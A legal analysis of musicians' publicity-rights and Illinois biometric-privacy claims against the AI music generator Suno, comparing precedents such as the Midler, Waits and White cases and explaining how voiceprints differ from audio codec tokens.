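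Tom Waits won a similar case against Frito-Lay. The company's agency, Tracy-Locke, wanted a corn chip radio commercial that resembled his song "Step Right Up". It hired Stephen Carter, a fan who had spent ten years perfecting an imitation of Waits's raspy voice. The agency's producer worried about a lawsuit and recorded another version with a different singer, but Frito-Lay chose Carter's. A jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation of his voice. Judge Boochever (1992) upheld both awards in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc*.

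At the trial, Frito-Lay argued that it had copied only Waits's style, and Waits's own lawyer agreed that style was free to copy. The trial judge told the jurors that the imitation had to make people who knew Waits's voice believe he was singing, and that it was "not enough that they were reminded of plaintiff". Most of the songs in the complaint against Suno would probably fail that test, since the plaintiffs say that the songs evoke musicians but don't say that they fool anyone. But Boochever noted that the instruction effectively added a confusion requirement to the Midler rule, and he left open whether the instruction was correct.

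Boochever also did not fully define where voice ends and style begins. Frito-Lay had asked for a jury instruction that classified mood, phrasing and timing as style. The trial judge refused to give it, and Boochever found the other instructions clear enough without it. The plaintiffs suing Suno, however, list phrasing, along with timbre, among the qualities of Buddy Guy's voice. If phrasing counts as style, their evidence of vocal imitation is weaker.

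When the Supreme Court let Waits's award stand, *T-L/DDB Case May Impact National Ads*, an article in the advertising trade magazine Adweek, described California as the only state with laws protecting style. Waits had won over the imitation of his voice, not his style, but the mistake is understandable because it is hard to copy his growling delivery without also copying the sound of his voice.

### White and Carson

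The plaintiffs' favourite precedent is a 1992 federal appeals court decision about a Samsung advertisement. The advertisement showed a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*, the television show on which Vanna White turned the letters. The caption was "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." The court held that White could sue under California's judge-made law, although Samsung hadn't used her name, voice or a close likeness. The plaintiffs argue that Suno's songs can likewise evoke Isbell without being mistaken for his work, and that Suno uses his name as well.

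The full court declined Samsung's request to reconsider, and Judge Kozinski (1993), in *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc*, dissented with two colleagues. He objected that the decision made it unlawful merely to remind the public of a celebrity. Only the game board made people think of White, he pointed out, and a monkey in a wig beside it would have done so just as well, so in his view the court had given her a right in "what she does for a living". The same objection could be made to claims over many of Suno's results, such as the smoky stage it drew for Buddy Guy.

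Kozinski's dissent, which isn't the law, helps Suno less than it first seems. He accepted that White had an exclusive right to the commercial use of her name, likeness, signature and voice, and objected that the court had extended the right beyond these. Suno's product responds to names, and if that counts as using them, the name claims fit even his narrow version of the right.

Judge Brown (1983) had already dealt with a catchphrase in *Carson v. Here's Johnny Portable Toilets, Inc*. According to a case summary by Pfotenhauer, the company's founder, Earl Braxton, admitted that he wouldn't have chosen its name if people hadn't associated "Here's Johnny" with the television host Johnny Carson. The court held that the phrase alone was enough to take Carson's identity under Michigan law. Judge Kennedy dissented because she didn't think the right of publicity should cover things "merely associated"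 with a person.

The majority added that the company could have used Carson's full name, John William Carson, without infringing his right, as the Digital Media Law Project's *Michigan Right of Publicity Law* explains. The public didn't know him by it. Using a person's real name therefore doesn't always infringe the right, at least in Michigan. Suno could cite this remark in its defense over the prompt "Lonnie Rashid Lynn", Common's real name, although its software apparently connected that name with him.

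### What this case may lack

In all four cases, the company picked one well-known person and presented an imitation or reminder of that person to the public.

| Case | What the company used | Evidence that it meant that person | Where the public met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midler | A soundalike | The agency had first tried to hire Midler | Television commercial |
| Waits | A soundalike | Carter's imitation worried the agency's own staff | Radio commercial |
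| White | A robot and a game board | The joke depended on thinking of White | Advertisement |
| Carson | A catchphrase | The founder admitted it | Brand name |
| Isbell (alleged) | A name that the user types | Suno's software responds to the name | Song, description and image made for the user |

Suno apparently didn't pick Isbell or anyone else. The user chooses the musician, and the song goes first to that user. The song is part of what Suno sells, not an advertisement for a separate product like a car or a bag of corn chips. The plaintiffs reply that Suno is worse than an advertiser because it built a machine that can impersonate everyone. They quote the White decision's warning that a list of nine forbidden methods would only challenge advertisers to find a tenth, and say that Suno found it.

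The lack of an advertisement weakens the voice claims most, because the Midler rule requires a deliberate imitation used to sell a product. The plaintiffs generated a Ford jingle from the name "The Chicks", presumably to allude to Midler's case. If Ford broadcast the jingle and the voice was recognisably Natalie Maines's, her claim would look much like Midler's, but the obvious defendant would be Ford rather than Suno.

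A more recent case suggests that a claim doesn't require a celebrity endorsement. Two voice actors sued the AI company Lovo for selling clones of their voices under invented names. In 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their main trademark claims, partly because their voices were tools of their trade and not brands, as the law firm Fredrikson (2025) explains. But he let their claims under New York's publicity statute go ahead. Isbell's case differs because Suno responded to his name but may not have copied his voice.

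### The argument step by step

The plaintiffs' reasoning about names has three premises:

1. The name calls up a particular person.
2. The song, description and image evoke that person.
3. Suno sells the service that produces them.

They conclude that Suno uses the person's identity commercially.

Suno can answer the first premise by arguing that a name may call up only facts, as an encyclopedia heading does. For example, Guy Forsyth doesn't own the fact that he plays blues. The plaintiffs concede that a music service may use a name as a "locator" to help people find a musician's work. They say Suno instead uses it as a "retrieval key" to what its model has learned about the musician.

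The distinction between imitating a style and using a person's identity is less clear than it sounds. On Pandora, a listener can type in a musician's name and get a station of similar music, much of it by other people, so Pandora also uses the name to select a sound. The plaintiffs could answer that Pandora plays the named musician's recordings too, pays royalties and doesn't generate substitutes for those recordings. Those are good reasons to treat Suno differently, but they concern payment and competition, not identity. The plaintiffs' premise that the name refers to a person is still fairly strong, since someone who types "Franz Nicolay" means Nicolay, and Suno's output included an accordion, which he plays.

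The second premise is the weakest. Radio listeners thought of Waits because of what they heard in the commercial, whereas Suno's user was already thinking of Isbell. Few people would probably connect "Paper Bell" with him without knowing the prompt. The plaintiffs could reply that context matters, since viewers recognised White mainly from the game board. But Samsung put the game board in its advertisement, while here the user supplies the name. This reply is stronger where Suno repeats the name itself, as it did in the title "Guy Forsyth".

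The plaintiffs could try to drop the second premise, because all the publicity laws in the case protect names. But the resemblance is their best answer to the comparison with a search engine, since it suggests that the name shaped the song.

Suno answers the third premise by saying that subscribers pay for a tool that makes any kind of song. The plaintiffs argue that a name that works in Suno must be valuable to Suno, much as Noonan asked in Midler's case why the agency, Young & Rubicam, had sought her out if her voice had no value. But the agency sought out Midler specifically, whereas a model trained on tens of millions of recordings could learn a name that nobody at Suno ever thought about.

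### The promise not to claim a style

The plaintiffs' claim about names is compatible with their promise not to claim any genre or style, because Suno could stop responding to names and still make blues or Americana for anyone who asked.

Their claim about training is much harder to reconcile with it. They allege that Suno uses the identities it extracted "with each deployment of the model to generate music". By that reasoning, someone who asks for "slow blues, male voice" is using a product that exploits the identity of every blues singer in the training data, even though the prompt contains no names.

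The plaintiffs could say they object to how Suno built its model, not to the blues it produces. They write that Suno could have trained the model on descriptions of sounds that weren't linked to performers' names. But they accuse Suno of taking attributes such as phrasing, tone and timing, and a model can hardly learn blues from recordings without learning those. They also say that a copyright licence wouldn't have made the extraction lawful. If they're right, a company might need permission from every performer before teaching a model a style. That would give musicians a veto over machines learning a genre from their records, though not ownership of the genre.

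### Six hard examples

Under the narrower version of the plaintiffs' rule, a company uses a musician's identity if its product accepts the musician's name and returns something that evokes the musician, even if the imitation is poor. Suno's rule is that people may use a name to describe a sound. Taken literally, it would also have allowed the agency to tell Hedwig to sound like Midler. Suno's comparison with a producer who asks for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe" therefore works only if the result does not copy his voice.

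A human tribute singer who advertises a night of Isbell's songs satisfies all three of the plaintiffs' premises. The plaintiffs stress that Suno works on a scale no person could match, but they don't list scale among the elements for Illinois or California. Tribute acts aren't always legally safe. In 1981 a federal judge in New Jersey thought Elvis Presley's estate would probably win its publicity claim against a show that imitated his concerts. By contrast, according to the Tom Waits Library's *Copyright*, Waits didn't sue his imitator, Carter, who had earned only a standard fee and became one of his best witnesses. Suno's rule would let the tribute singer use Isbell's name to describe the show.

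Suppose instead that a user asks for "literate Southern songwriter, clear male voice, fingerpicked guitar" and gets a song much like Isbell's. The plaintiffs' rule about names doesn't apply, but their claim about training does. They also argue that Suno organises its product around identities, citing online tutorials that teach users to imitate an act without naming it. The tutorials could equally show that a good description of a style is enough to produce an imitation. The song is lawful under Suno's rule, and under the Midler rule it would become a problem only if someone used a close copy of Isbell's voice to sell something.

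If entering the name "Guy Forsyth" produces only generic blues, the plaintiffs would still count it as a use of his identity, because Suno accepted his name and returned music that suits him. Suno would say the result proves that it supplies only a style. The plaintiffs have the better argument under a law that protects names even when the music doesn't resemble the artist's, provided that responding to a name counts as using it. But if "blues-rock" would have produced the same song, Forsyth's name added very little that Suno could sell.

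Eduardo Calle's saxophone tone could in principle identify him. In 1974 a court let the racing driver Lothar Motschenbacher sue over a cigarette commercial in which his face wasn't visible, because some viewers recognised his car. To make a similar argument, Calle would need listeners who could recognise him from a few bars. The plaintiffs' rule doesn't require such listeners, since Suno accepted his name, while Suno's rule treats a Latin jazz saxophone as a style, so his tone matters mainly to the claim about training.

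Maria Schneider's persona and style are almost impossible to separate. She composes for a jazz orchestra and leads it, so listeners hear other people playing, but they can recognise how she combines harmonies and instruments. If that way of composing were by itself part of her legal identity, a student who learned to write the same way would be using her identity too. Her claim would fit the plaintiffs' promise about style only if it rested on her name. Even a test based on her name is imperfect, because the prompt was "Maria Schneider Orchestra", and "orchestra" also describes the music. Suno's rule would allow both the prompt and the sound.

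The last example is a little-known musician whose name works as a prompt. Waits's case helps such a musician somewhat, because Boochever rejected the idea that only superstars are "widely known". But a voice can still be too obscure. The law firm McPherson LLP describes a case over a recording of a woman named Burger, who wasn't a professional singer and whose voice only her family could identify. The court found that her voice had no commercial value. Isbell and the other plaintiffs avoid this problem by relying on names, and argue that obscurity is no defence if Suno made the name useful in its product. Suno would reply that even an unknown musician's name can describe a sound.

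Most of the plaintiffs' proposed subclasses include musicians simply because Suno accepts their names. But software can accept a name without recognising anyone, and musicians can share one. The composer of the *Star Wars* music and a famous classical guitarist are both called John Williams. If Suno turned that name into film music, it would hardly have used the guitarist's identity, but a test based on accepted names would include both men.

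## Commercial use and the free-speech defence

Even if responding to a name counts as using a musician's identity, most of the publicity laws in the case also require that the use serve advertising or trade, so the musicians have to connect the prompt with something Suno sells. A commercial use can still be lawful, because the First Amendment protects many songs, films and games about real people that companies sell for profit.

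### When a name helps to make a sale

The plaintiffs rely mainly on Suno's subscriptions. In their original complaint in *Isbell v. Suno, Inc* (2026), they argue that being able to call up a musician by name gives people a reason to subscribe and keep paying, which makes musicians' identities "an essential part of what Suno is selling". They contrast this with traditional advertising, in which a company presents a celebrity's identity to the public, whereas Suno, they say, builds the identity into its product and lets users call it up on demand.

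Illinois law may be a problem for this argument. It defines a commercial purpose as the public use or "holding out" of someone's identity in connection with a sale, in advertising or for fundraising. In *Huston v. Hearst Communications*, a subscriber to *Good Housekeeping* sued the magazine's publisher for selling mailing lists that included her name. The federal appeals court that covers Illinois ruled against her in 2022 because Hearst had sold her name as part of the lists but hadn't used it to persuade anyone to buy them. On that reading, a company can sell a product containing people's names without breaking the Illinois publicity law, as long as the names don't help to make the sale.

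People-search websites have fared worse in court in the same state. Whitepages let visitors look up a name and see a free preview of the person's details, then charged for more. Stephanie Lukis sued over a preview that included her name, and in 2020 a federal judge in Chicago refused to dismiss the case because the preview advertised the company's paid service. Hearst also sold personal information, but Whitepages showed Lukis's identity to potential customers before they paid.

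A Suno subscriber who types "Jason Isbell" has already paid, so the situation looks like *Huston*. The plaintiffs' test with Buddy Guy's name is closer to the Whitepages case, because free users could hear only previews of v5.5 songs. If a fan typed Guy's name, liked the preview and subscribed to hear the whole song, Guy's name would have helped make a sale.

This is probably the plaintiffs' best answer to *Huston*, but it has gaps. Whitepages displayed Lukis's name in its own preview, whereas a Suno user supplies the name and may be the only person who hears the result, so Suno could argue that the use isn't public. The plaintiffs also don't identify anyone who subscribed for this reason. Suno's records could show how many free users upgraded soon after entering a musician's name.

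The same facts could produce different results in other states. In 2005, Florida's highest court ruled against the families of fishermen portrayed in *The Perfect Storm* because the film didn't directly promote a product. Calle lives in Florida, and Suno could make the same argument about the songs it called "Ed Calle". California's judge-made law is easier for the plaintiffs because any advantage to the defendant may be enough. New York's statute covers trade as well as advertising. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, Oetken (2025) allowed claims under that statute, including one about a voice clone that Lovo played in a pitch to investors.

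Japanese law would avoid the problem in *Huston*. In a 2012 case about the singing duo Pink Lady, Japan's Supreme Court said that exploiting a person's power to attract customers can be unlawful when the person's image is itself the product, as well as when it appears in an advertisement. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) reports that the Tokyo District Court recognised similar protection for voices on 30 September 2026. That case concerned more than 180 TikTok videos with an AI clone of an anime actor's voice, but the actor lost because the videos were already gone.

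### Tutorials, training data and investors

The plaintiffs also have evidence that looks more like ordinary advertising. They cite online tutorials by two Suno affiliates, who earn a commission when viewers subscribe through their links. One affiliate promised to teach viewers how to get a track similar to a particular artist's. The other played a clip that, the plaintiffs say, sounded identifiably like Justin Bieber. If Suno paid people to attract subscribers by promising Bieber's sound, a court could treat the videos much like the soundalike commercials in the Midler and Waits cases.

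Suno's responsibility for what the affiliates promised is less clear. One said Suno had approached him and offered the link, which shows that the company wanted him as a marketer but not that it approved his tutorial. The plaintiffs cite the Suno Spark Program to show that Suno can control its affiliates, since the programme's terms allow the company to review paid posts in advance and demand changes. But Spark is a separate programme, and the terms they cite took effect on 30 July 2026, months after both tutorials appeared. Suno apparently kept earning subscriptions through these affiliates without making them stop, which is a stronger point for the plaintiffs.

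The plaintiffs don't say that either affiliate promised the sound of Isbell, Lowery, Forsyth or Calle. A group of visual artists who sued the makers of AI image generators had a similar problem. In October 2023 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed their publicity claims, with permission to try again, because they hadn't explained how the companies used their particular names to sell anything. The musicians have done better on one point, since they tested each plaintiff's name or band and reported what Suno produced, but they still need to connect those names with a sale.

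The plaintiffs' argument about Suno's training data is weaker. In August 2024 Suno acknowledged that it had trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. It also published a letter saying that its service improves as its AI learns more. The plaintiffs call these statements a "holding out" of musicians' identities. But Suno made the first one in a court filing, and a claim to have trained on nearly everyone's music doesn't identify any particular musician, such as Guy Forsyth.

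The plaintiffs also allege, on information and belief, that investors value Suno largely because it can generate unlimited songs from the identities it has stored. Even if that is true, a high valuation isn't a use of anyone's name. It would be better evidence if Suno had typed a musician's name during a demonstration for investors. Suno could still argue that a private pitch isn't a public use, and that "fundraising" in the Illinois law means collecting donations rather than selling shares.

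Suno's most obvious use of a musician in advertising was a commercial with Mary J. Blige, who isn't suing. According to Klein, the company withdrew it after learning that she hadn't authorised it. An unauthorised advertisement is the classic basis for a publicity claim, but that claim would belong to Blige. It wouldn't help Isbell show that Suno makes commercial use of a musician's name when a user types it.

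### Whether the user or Suno uses the name

Suno argued in its motion to dismiss that a prompt is the user's act, not the company's, according to The Tokyo Ticker, which cites Music Business Worldwide. The plaintiffs had anticipated this argument in August, when they wrote that Suno designed, trained and sold the system before anyone typed a name, and that their tests only revealed what it could already do. They therefore consider the user's creative purpose irrelevant.

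Suno can draw a useful comparison with a 2008 copyright case about a cable company whose customers could record programmes on its central computers. A federal appeals court decided that the customers made the copies, since they chose what to record and the equipment responded automatically. Suno's software also responds automatically, but it determines the melody, words, instruments and voice, whereas the cable company's equipment stored a programme that already existed. Suno is more like a portrait studio that paints and sells pictures of whomever the customer names.

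A case about an AI app supports the plaintiffs on this point. Kyland Young, a former reality television contestant, sued NeoCortext, the company behind the face-swapping app Reface, according to Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext*. Users chose whose picture to put their own face on, but the trial judge still found that Young had plausibly alleged that NeoCortext knowingly used his name or likeness, as Loeb & Loeb's *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024) reports. The comparison is imperfect because NeoCortext offered users a library that contained images of Young, while Suno may never have made any decision about Forsyth. Some of the laws, including Tennessee's, require a knowing use.

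The plaintiffs' evidence also has a practical problem. The people who typed the names in the tests were working for the plaintiffs, and a person can hardly complain about a use that his own lawyers requested. People outside the case have surely typed "Taylor Swift" into Suno many times, but they may never have typed "Guy Forsyth". The plaintiffs answer that Suno wronged Forsyth by making his name work as a prompt, whether or not anyone used it. If a judge requires proof that a customer used the name, lesser-known musicians will need Suno's logs to provide it.

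Some internet companies in this position claim immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most liability for content that other people provide. The yearbook website Classmates made this claim along with free-speech and preemption arguments, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Boshears v. PeopleConnect, Inc* (2022). Neither Klein nor The Tokyo Ticker mentions immunity among the arguments in Suno's motion.

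Immunity would be a poor fit for Suno anyway. The user provides two words and Suno's software produces everything else, so Suno could hardly describe the song as someone else's content. Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property claims. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the exception includes state laws, but the one that reviews Kelley's decisions applied it to a state trademark claim in 2007. Another applied it to a newsreader's publicity claim against Facebook in 2021.

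### What the First Amendment protects

Suno's free-speech argument is that people use musicians' names as shorthand for a sound. Reviewers and producers do this all the time, and the First Amendment protects them. But the plaintiffs are suing Suno, not the person who types the name, so Suno has to show that the First Amendment also protects its own response to the name.

The plaintiffs reply that Suno uses names as "a feature of a commercial product" and not only as an aid to expression. That answer is incomplete, because novels and films are also commercial products and receive full protection. Courts give less protection to commercial speech, which mainly means advertising. The visual artists suing over image generators relied on this distinction in *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al* (2023), after the art website DeviantArt raised the First Amendment against their publicity claims.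 Under this distinction, Suno's defence is weaker for an affiliate's promise of Bieber's sound than for a song.

The Supreme Court has decided only one right of publicity case. In 1972 an Ohio television station filmed Hugo Zacchini's human cannonball act at a county fair and showed all 15 seconds of it on the news. Five years later the Court ruled by five votes to four that the First Amendment didn't protect the station. Broadcasting the entire act threatened Zacchini's living, since people who had seen it on television had less reason to pay to see it in person. The musicians similarly argue that Suno's songs replace work they could have licensed. But Suno generates new performances, whereas the station broadcast Zacchini's own.

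California's highest court dealt with imitation more directly in 2001, in *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup*. Saderup, an artist, sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy trio. The court asked whether a celebrity's likeness was raw material for a new work or the "very sum and substance" of it. In a close case, a judge can also ask whether the work's value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. Saderup lost because his drawing was skilful but conventional, and the shirts sold because the Stooges were famous.

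Two later California cases about this transformative-use test involved musicians. DC Comics had turned the blues-rock brothers Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-human, half-worm villains called the Autumn brothers. The Winters lost in 2003 because the comics had made them into something new. In 2011, an appeals court sided with the rock band No Doubt against Activision, whose video game *Band Hero* let players make realistic avatars of the band's members perform songs that the band had never agreed to perform. The court found that the avatars were still doing what had made the band famous, so the creative work in the rest of the game didn't protect Activision.

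Two former college quarterbacks, Ryan Hart and Sam Keller, won similar rulings in 2013 against the games company Electronic Arts. Its football games included players with the same positions, builds and shirt numbers as real athletes. Electronic Arts pointed out that users could change how the players looked, but the majority in each case focused on what the company had supplied, a realistic athlete playing football. Both decisions were two to one, and the dissenting judges wanted to consider each game as a whole.

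Electronic Arts left the athletes' names out of its football games but reproduced their physical details, and users could add the names themselves. With Suno, the user starts with the musician's name and the software adds the rest. Hart and Keller therefore help a musician mainly if the software's output is recognisably that musician.

### One song and the whole model

"Paper Bell" would probably pass the California test. It is a new song that doesn't clearly portray Isbell, so someone who came across it on a playlist would have no reason to value it for his fame. The weak resemblance therefore helps Suno's defence as well as weakening the plaintiffs' evidence.

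If "Stone Blues in My Shoes" does closely reproduce Buddy Guy's voice, however, its new words and melody might not protect Suno, just as an unfamiliar song did not protect Activision. A synthetic Guy singing electric Chicago blues would be doing what made the real one famous. The song that Suno generated from Common's real name is harder to classify. Its chorus repeats "Lonnie Rashid Lynn" and includes the words "three names, one man". The reference to him is unusually clear, but the First Amendment ordinarily lets people write songs about someone without permission.

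Suno's argument is stronger if a judge considers the model as a whole. Isbell's recordings would be a tiny part of its raw material, and people can use the model for many purposes unrelated to any plaintiff. However, only the dissenting judges in the football cases wanted to apply the test this way. The majorities looked at what the company had done with one athlete, and a judge who followed them would look at what Suno does with the name "Jason Isbell".

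The test also may not apply to the plaintiffs' claim about training, because it compares a person's likeness with a finished work that an audience can see or hear, and a model's internal numbers are not such a work. Suno could cite a 2011 Supreme Court decision that treated the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions as speech. But drug companies bought those data to learn what each doctor prescribed, while Suno's users never see what its model has stored. The First Amendment may protect the songs Suno generates without protecting any use of performers' identities in training.

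Suno's argument that the user alone is acting is also hard to reconcile with its free-speech defence. To call a song transformative, the company has to point to the creative material in it, and a user who typed only "Guy Forsyth" contributed almost none. Suno could say its software supplied the creativity, but that would weaken its argument about users.

A judge may be unable to settle the defence early in the case. Suno has argued both preemption and the First Amendment, which were among the main arguments that the law firm Perkins Coie expected other AI companies to copy from NeoCortext. NeoCortext used them but failed to get Young's case dismissed. According to Loeb & Loeb, the appeals court held that a jury could reasonably find the face swaps insufficiently transformative, since Young alleged that they showed him in the roles that had made him known. Suno has a better chance than NeoCortext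 had, because most of its songs portray the musician far less clearly than a photograph does.

Kelley would also have to decide which free-speech test to apply. The transformative-use test began in California, and not every state accepts it. Missouri's highest court rejected it in 2003, in a case about a comic-book gangster who shared a hockey player's name, and asked instead whether the use was predominantly commercial. In Illinois, she might not need a constitutional test for the songs themselves, because the state's publicity law exempts musical works that aren't advertisements.

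## Whether Suno made voiceprints of singers

The plaintiffs allege in one count of the original complaint that Suno broke Illinois's biometric privacy law, BIPA, by making voiceprints of singers while preparing its training data. This count doesn't require an advertisement, a recognisable song or a user who types a name. The other 16 counts don't require a voiceprint, although Houghton described the whole suit in November as being over "unauthorized AI voiceprints and likenesses".

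This count depends more than any other on how Suno's software works. Suno's data very likely preserve the sound of individual voices. The plaintiffs have much less evidence that Suno had any way to identify singers by their voices, which most courts have required.

### What the Illinois law requires

Illinois passed BIPA in 2008, after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and people worried about what would happen to its database. A person can change a stolen password but not a fingerprint or a voice. The law covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, and scans of a hand or face. It gives companies five main duties:

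- Before collecting such data, tell the person in writing what they are for and how long the company will keep them, and get written consent.
- Publish a policy on how long the company keeps the data and when it destroys them.
- Don't sell, trade or otherwise profit from the data.
- Don't disclose the data without consent or another legal reason.
- Store the data with reasonable care.

Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue. In 2019 Illinois's highest court let a mother sue the amusement park company Six Flags for taking her 14-year-old son's thumbprint, although she alleged no further harm. A singer in Illinois therefore wouldn't have to prove any lost income.

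According to the *Class Action Complaint*, Suno compresses recordings into tokens that measure a singer's "pitch contours, formant structure, harmonic balance, breath dynamics, and timing patterns". (Formants are resonances of the throat and mouth, which differ between people and between vowels.) The plaintiffs say that Suno stored these measurements under singers' names, much as a bank stores a customer's voice to check later callers. In their view, Suno broke the law when it did this, before it had trained a model or generated a song.

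To win on this theory, a singer would have to show that:

1. Suno had measurements of the singer's voice, and not only a copy of a recording.
2. Those measurements could identify the singer.
3. Suno took some active step to obtain or create them.
4. Suno didn't get the singer's informed written consent.
5. Enough of this happened in Illinois.

The fourth point should be easy to prove, since nothing suggests that Suno asked the singers whose recordings it scraped. The first, second and fifth are much harder.

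The ban on profiting may also cover only trade in the biometric data themselves, not products made with their help. Google (2026) argues this in defending a similar suit over its music generator Lyria. A federal judge in Seattle took a similar view in 2021, in a case about photos that Microsoft had obtained for research on face recognition. But he thought the ban could also apply if a product incorporated the data so fully that selling the product amounted to distributing the data. The musicians would have to argue that Suno's subscribers are paying for access to voiceprints inside its model.

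### A recording, a code and a template

BIPA covers voiceprints but doesn't define them. Google cites a law dictionary and a 2017 opinion by the Illinois attorney general, both of which describe a voiceprint as a measurement that identifies a person. The musicians similarly define it as a representation of a voice's unique characteristics "that can be used to identify that person". The two sides therefore disagree more about whether a music company's data qualify as voiceprints than about the definition.

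| | What it stores | Can it reproduce the performance? | Can it identify the singer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | The sound wave | Yes | Only after further analysis |
| Codec tokens | A compressed version of the sound | Yes, closely | Only after further analysis |
| Speaker template | A summary of the voice | No | Yes, by comparison with another template |

Codec tokens are more like an MP3 file than a template. An MP3 also stores a recording as numbers, and anyone who knows Isbell's voice can recognise it when the file is played. If tokens were voiceprints just because another program could use them to identify someone, every music download would be a voiceprint too. The plaintiffs blur the distinction between a recording and a voiceprint when they define their proposed BIPA group as living Illinois musicians whose recordings contain "voiceprints or vocal identifiers".

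Adding a singer's name to data doesn't by itself make the data a voiceprint. A cassette labelled "Jason Isbell" identifies the singer only because someone wrote the label. The bank in the plaintiffs' comparison also attaches a name to its data, but its software can check whether a new, unlabelled recording comes from the same person. The plaintiffs need to show that Suno's data could be used in a similar way.

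### How software recognises a voice

A speaker verification program turns each recording into a list of numbers, called a vector. It then compares the vector from a new recording with a stored one by calculating their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two vectors. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. A result of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

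Suppose a program has stored the vector (4, 3, 0) for Ike Reilly, the plaintiff who lives in Illinois. All the numbers here are invented. A new recording of him gives (3, 4, 0), and a recording of another singer gives (0, 3, 4). Each vector has length 5.

| New recording | Calculation | Similarity | Result with a threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reilly | (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 | 0.96 | Accept |
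| Another singer | (0 + 9 + 0) / 25 | 0.36 | Reject |

Real systems use a few hundred numbers per voice. Engineers choose the threshold by testing the system on known speakers. A higher threshold lets fewer impostors through but rejects the right person more often.

This comparison works because engineers train the program to give similar vectors to recordings of the same person, whatever that person is saying. Engineers train a codec to reproduce sound, so its tokens change with every vowel, note and drumbeat. Comparing raw tokens would therefore be a poor way to recognise anyone. Two singers performing one song over the same backing track might produce more similar tokens than Reilly would on two different songs. Some features on the plaintiffs' list have the same weakness. Pitch and timing depend heavily on the song. Formants reveal more about the singer but also change with the vowel.

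The plaintiffs have a better argument based on the trained music model. That model calculates how probable a sequence of tokens is, given some text. Someone could give it the tokens of an unidentified song, first with the text "Ike Reilly" and then with "Jason Isbell". If the tokens were four times as probable with Reilly's name, that would suggest Reilly was the more likely singer. A music generator could therefore be used to recognise singers, even if Suno never used it that way. This would support the plaintiffs' claim that an AI model could use Suno's data to identify unknown voices.

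But this would work only if the model had learned singers' names, and Suno says it kept artists' names out of its training metadata. The model might also be recognising Reilly's guitar or his producer's habits instead of his voice. Experts could check this with unaccompanied singing from recordings that weren't in the training data.

The argument also conflicts with the plaintiffs' timeline. They say the violation was complete "before any model was trained", but a model can't recognise anyone until Suno has trained it. They could drop the claim about timing without losing the count, because they also allege that each later use of the data was a further violation.

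A more conventional voiceprint could exist elsewhere in Suno's software. The leaked code gathered podcasts, and companies that prepare such recordings often use programs that work out who is speaking when, normally by computing speaker vectors. The published accounts of the leak don't mention such a program, and it would mostly have measured the voices of podcast hosts. But if Suno used a similar program to sort recordings by singer, the plaintiffs would have much stronger evidence than the tokens.

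### Whether the data must be able to identify someone

The leading decision on this point, *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), concerns faces. Clayton Zellmer didn't use Facebook, but his friends uploaded photos of him. Facebook's software turned each face in a photo into a string of numbers called a face signature, then compared it with the stored templates of Facebook users. A federal appeals court ruled that Zellmer's face signatures weren't biometric identifiers because they couldn't identify him. But the court rejected the idea that BIPA protects only a company's own users, which helps singers who have never used Suno.

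Google says the same reasoning defeats claims about training music models. It also relies on *Martell v. X Corp*, in which Judge Sunil Harjani, who is also the judge in the musicians' case against Google, dismissed a case about software that gives each uploaded photo a unique code. He found that such a code could identify the photo without measuring anyone's face. Suno says it checks whether users' uploads match existing recordings. If it uses an audio version of such codes, claims based on them would probably fail for the same reason.

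Bloomberg Law's *Northwestern University Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos* (2026) reports that in April 2026 another Illinois judge dismissed a case over a photo-sharing platform at university events because the plaintiff hadn't adequately alleged that the platform collected biometric identifiers. The musicians have at least described how Suno's data might identify them. They allege that Suno kept each singer's name with the sound, whereas Google says the plaintiffs in the case against it describe a process that made the recordings anonymous and mixed them together.

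Plaintiffs have fared somewhat better in cases about voices. Shannon Carpenter sued McDonald's over an automated assistant that took drive-through orders. In an opinion published by FindLaw, the judge found it reasonable to infer, though far from proven, that the system created voiceprints by measuring customers' voices. He dismissed only the claim that McDonald's had disclosed the data. That reasoning could help the musicians survive a motion to dismiss, but they would need better evidence later.

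A more recent case, *Delgado v. Meta*, concerns audio from Facebook and Messenger. When Meta first tried to have the case dismissed, it distinguished a voiceprint from a mere voice recording, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Natalie Delgado v. Meta Platforms* (2024). It later added that it had never used Natalie Delgado's recordings to identify her, but Judge Susan Illston refused to end the case in June 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* explains that the issue was whether Meta could identify her, not whether it had done so. *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit over Facebook, Messenger audio* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that the evidence conflicted on whether Meta could identify users by combining its voice-processing systems with their account data.

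*Delgado* would make it harder for Suno to argue in its defence that it wanted to make music, not recognise singers. Artists' names in Suno's files might serve the same purpose as Meta's account data. But the decision did not settle the technical question, and the musicians would still have to show that Suno's system could match a name to a voice.

Amazon's Alexa is a much clearer case because its Voice ID feature learns users' voices to recognise them. In November 2025 a judge let Illinois residents sue as a class if Amazon had created a voiceprint for them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alexa Users Win Class Status in Amazon Biometric Privacy Suit* (2025). Suno isn't known to have used its training data for anything comparable.

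None of these decisions binds Judge Kelley. Only the Illinois Supreme Court can settle what an Illinois statute means, and it has not ruled on identification. But in most of these decisions, the court asked whether the data could identify someone, so she will probably ask that too.

### Suno's consent screen

Before users who upload recordings of their own voices can save a voice, they must consent to Suno collecting and processing voice data that "may be considered biometric information" under some laws. The plaintiffs captured the consent screen on 21 April 2026 and say Suno never asked the musicians in its training data for similar consent.

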